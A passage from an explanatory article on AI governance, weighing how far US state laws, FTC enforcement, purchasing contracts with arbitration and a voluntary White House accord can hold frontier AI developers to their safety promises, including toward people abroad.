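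The fines are also small. In the earlier example, a developer saved $10 million by releasing a dangerous model three months early. If its framework required the delay and both states fined it the maximum for a single first violation, it would pay $2 million and still come out $8 million ahead. The laws work better as a way to force the disclosure of facts, which can then drive away a company's customers or expose it to other lawsuits.

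Neither law gives the patient in Jakarta a right to sue. California's definition of a catastrophic risk covers more than fifty deaths or serious injuries from a single incident and does not require the victims to be American. But an ordinary cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed the attack on the hospitals step by step, it would probably fall outside the definition, no matter how many patients died.

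American law against deceptive business practices covers a wider range of promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to them, and a 2006 law lets it act on behalf of foreign consumers if the company did something material in the United States. A first case often ends in an order to stop, but breaking the order can be very expensive. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over its handling of users' privacy. But a developer does not deceive consumers merely by changing its mind. The Commission would have to show, for instance, that the developer never meant to hire a promised auditor, or kept advertising one it had dismissed. Duball noticed that Trump left the Commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

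A lawsuit against Nike shows the reach and limits of such a law. In 1998 a Californian activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike over its statements about working conditions in Asian factories, including some in Indonesia. California's highest court let the case go ahead in 2002, and the company settled the next year for $1.5 million, which went to a group that monitors factories. The workers were not parties to the case and received no damages. Californian voters have since restricted such suits to people who have lost money or property themselves.

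Purchasing contracts are the easiest way to hold developers to their promises across borders. A hospital in Jakarta could refuse to buy a model unless the developer agreed to keep an independent auditor, show the hospital the findings and accept arbitration if it broke the agreement. More than 170 states, including Indonesia, the United States and China, have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. One hospital has little bargaining power, but the twenty states whose leaders signed the Call for Control in September could together insist on the same terms. But a contract protects only the buyer and anyone it names, so it would not help patients if an attacker used a free open-weight model against their hospital.

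### A first step or a substitute

Both Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the White House accord "a start". The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. The Seoul commitments offer a precedent. California made published frameworks compulsory for the largest developers sixteen months after the summit, and the European Union built a similar requirement into its code of practice for the AI Act. Developers had already written frameworks voluntarily, which showed legislators that the requirement was practical and made it harder to argue that it would ruin the industry. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also sees the accord as a positive step, but towards self-regulation. He adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

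Others expect the accord to take the place of a law. Basu describes it as Washington's answer to the worst run of safety failures so far, and reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished job. In 2023, the companies said their new commitments would last until regulation covered the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has passed no such regulation. Experiments published in 2019 by the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Michael Tomz and the psychologist Benoît Monin suggest one reason. Officials, activists and members of the public all became less supportive of government regulation when they learned that companies had adopted even modest voluntary measures.

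The record partly supports both readings. The same promises became law in California and the European Union but took the place of law at the US federal level, so they can hardly have decided the outcome on their own. Legislators copied the promises only where they already wanted to act.

Meeting the December and January deadlines will not settle whether a company wants a law or hopes to avoid one, because both kinds of company have good reason to hire an auditor on time. To use invented figures, if companies that want a law had a 95 per cent chance of hiring on time and the others had a 90 per cent chance, a timely hire would raise the probability that a company wants a law from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent. Publicly backing a bill to make the four layers compulsory would be stronger evidence. If companies that want a law had a 60 per cent chance of doing so and the others had a 10 per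 cent chance, such backing would raise the probability to 86 per cent.

A new Congress under Democratic leadership takes office in January 2027, and LaCasse reports that it expects debates on AI safety. Anthropic has already proposed legislation, so the companies to watch are those that have asked for less, such as Meta and Nvidia. If they supported a bill with penalties for failing an audit, the case that the accord is a first step toward binding law would be much stronger. It would look more like a substitute for law if they cited it as a reason to block state laws such as California's and New York's without putting anything comparable in their place.

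Audits later in the year could help show whether the accord constrains its signatories. If an auditor reported that a company's controls had failed, and the company then held back a model that its rivals were ready to match, that would be the first clear sign that the accord could lead a signatory to act against its commercial interests. It would suggest the opposite if six auditors found nothing wrong over the year, if nobody outside the boardrooms learned what they had found, or if the White House did not comment on a missed deadline.

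For people outside the United States, the important date is November 2027, when Britain hopes G20 leaders will approve the Manchester Compact. By then the auditors should have been working for most of a year. The companies could offer to show the auditors' findings to governments that had no part in the accord. Indonesia's government is one of these and, as a G20 member, could ask to see them.
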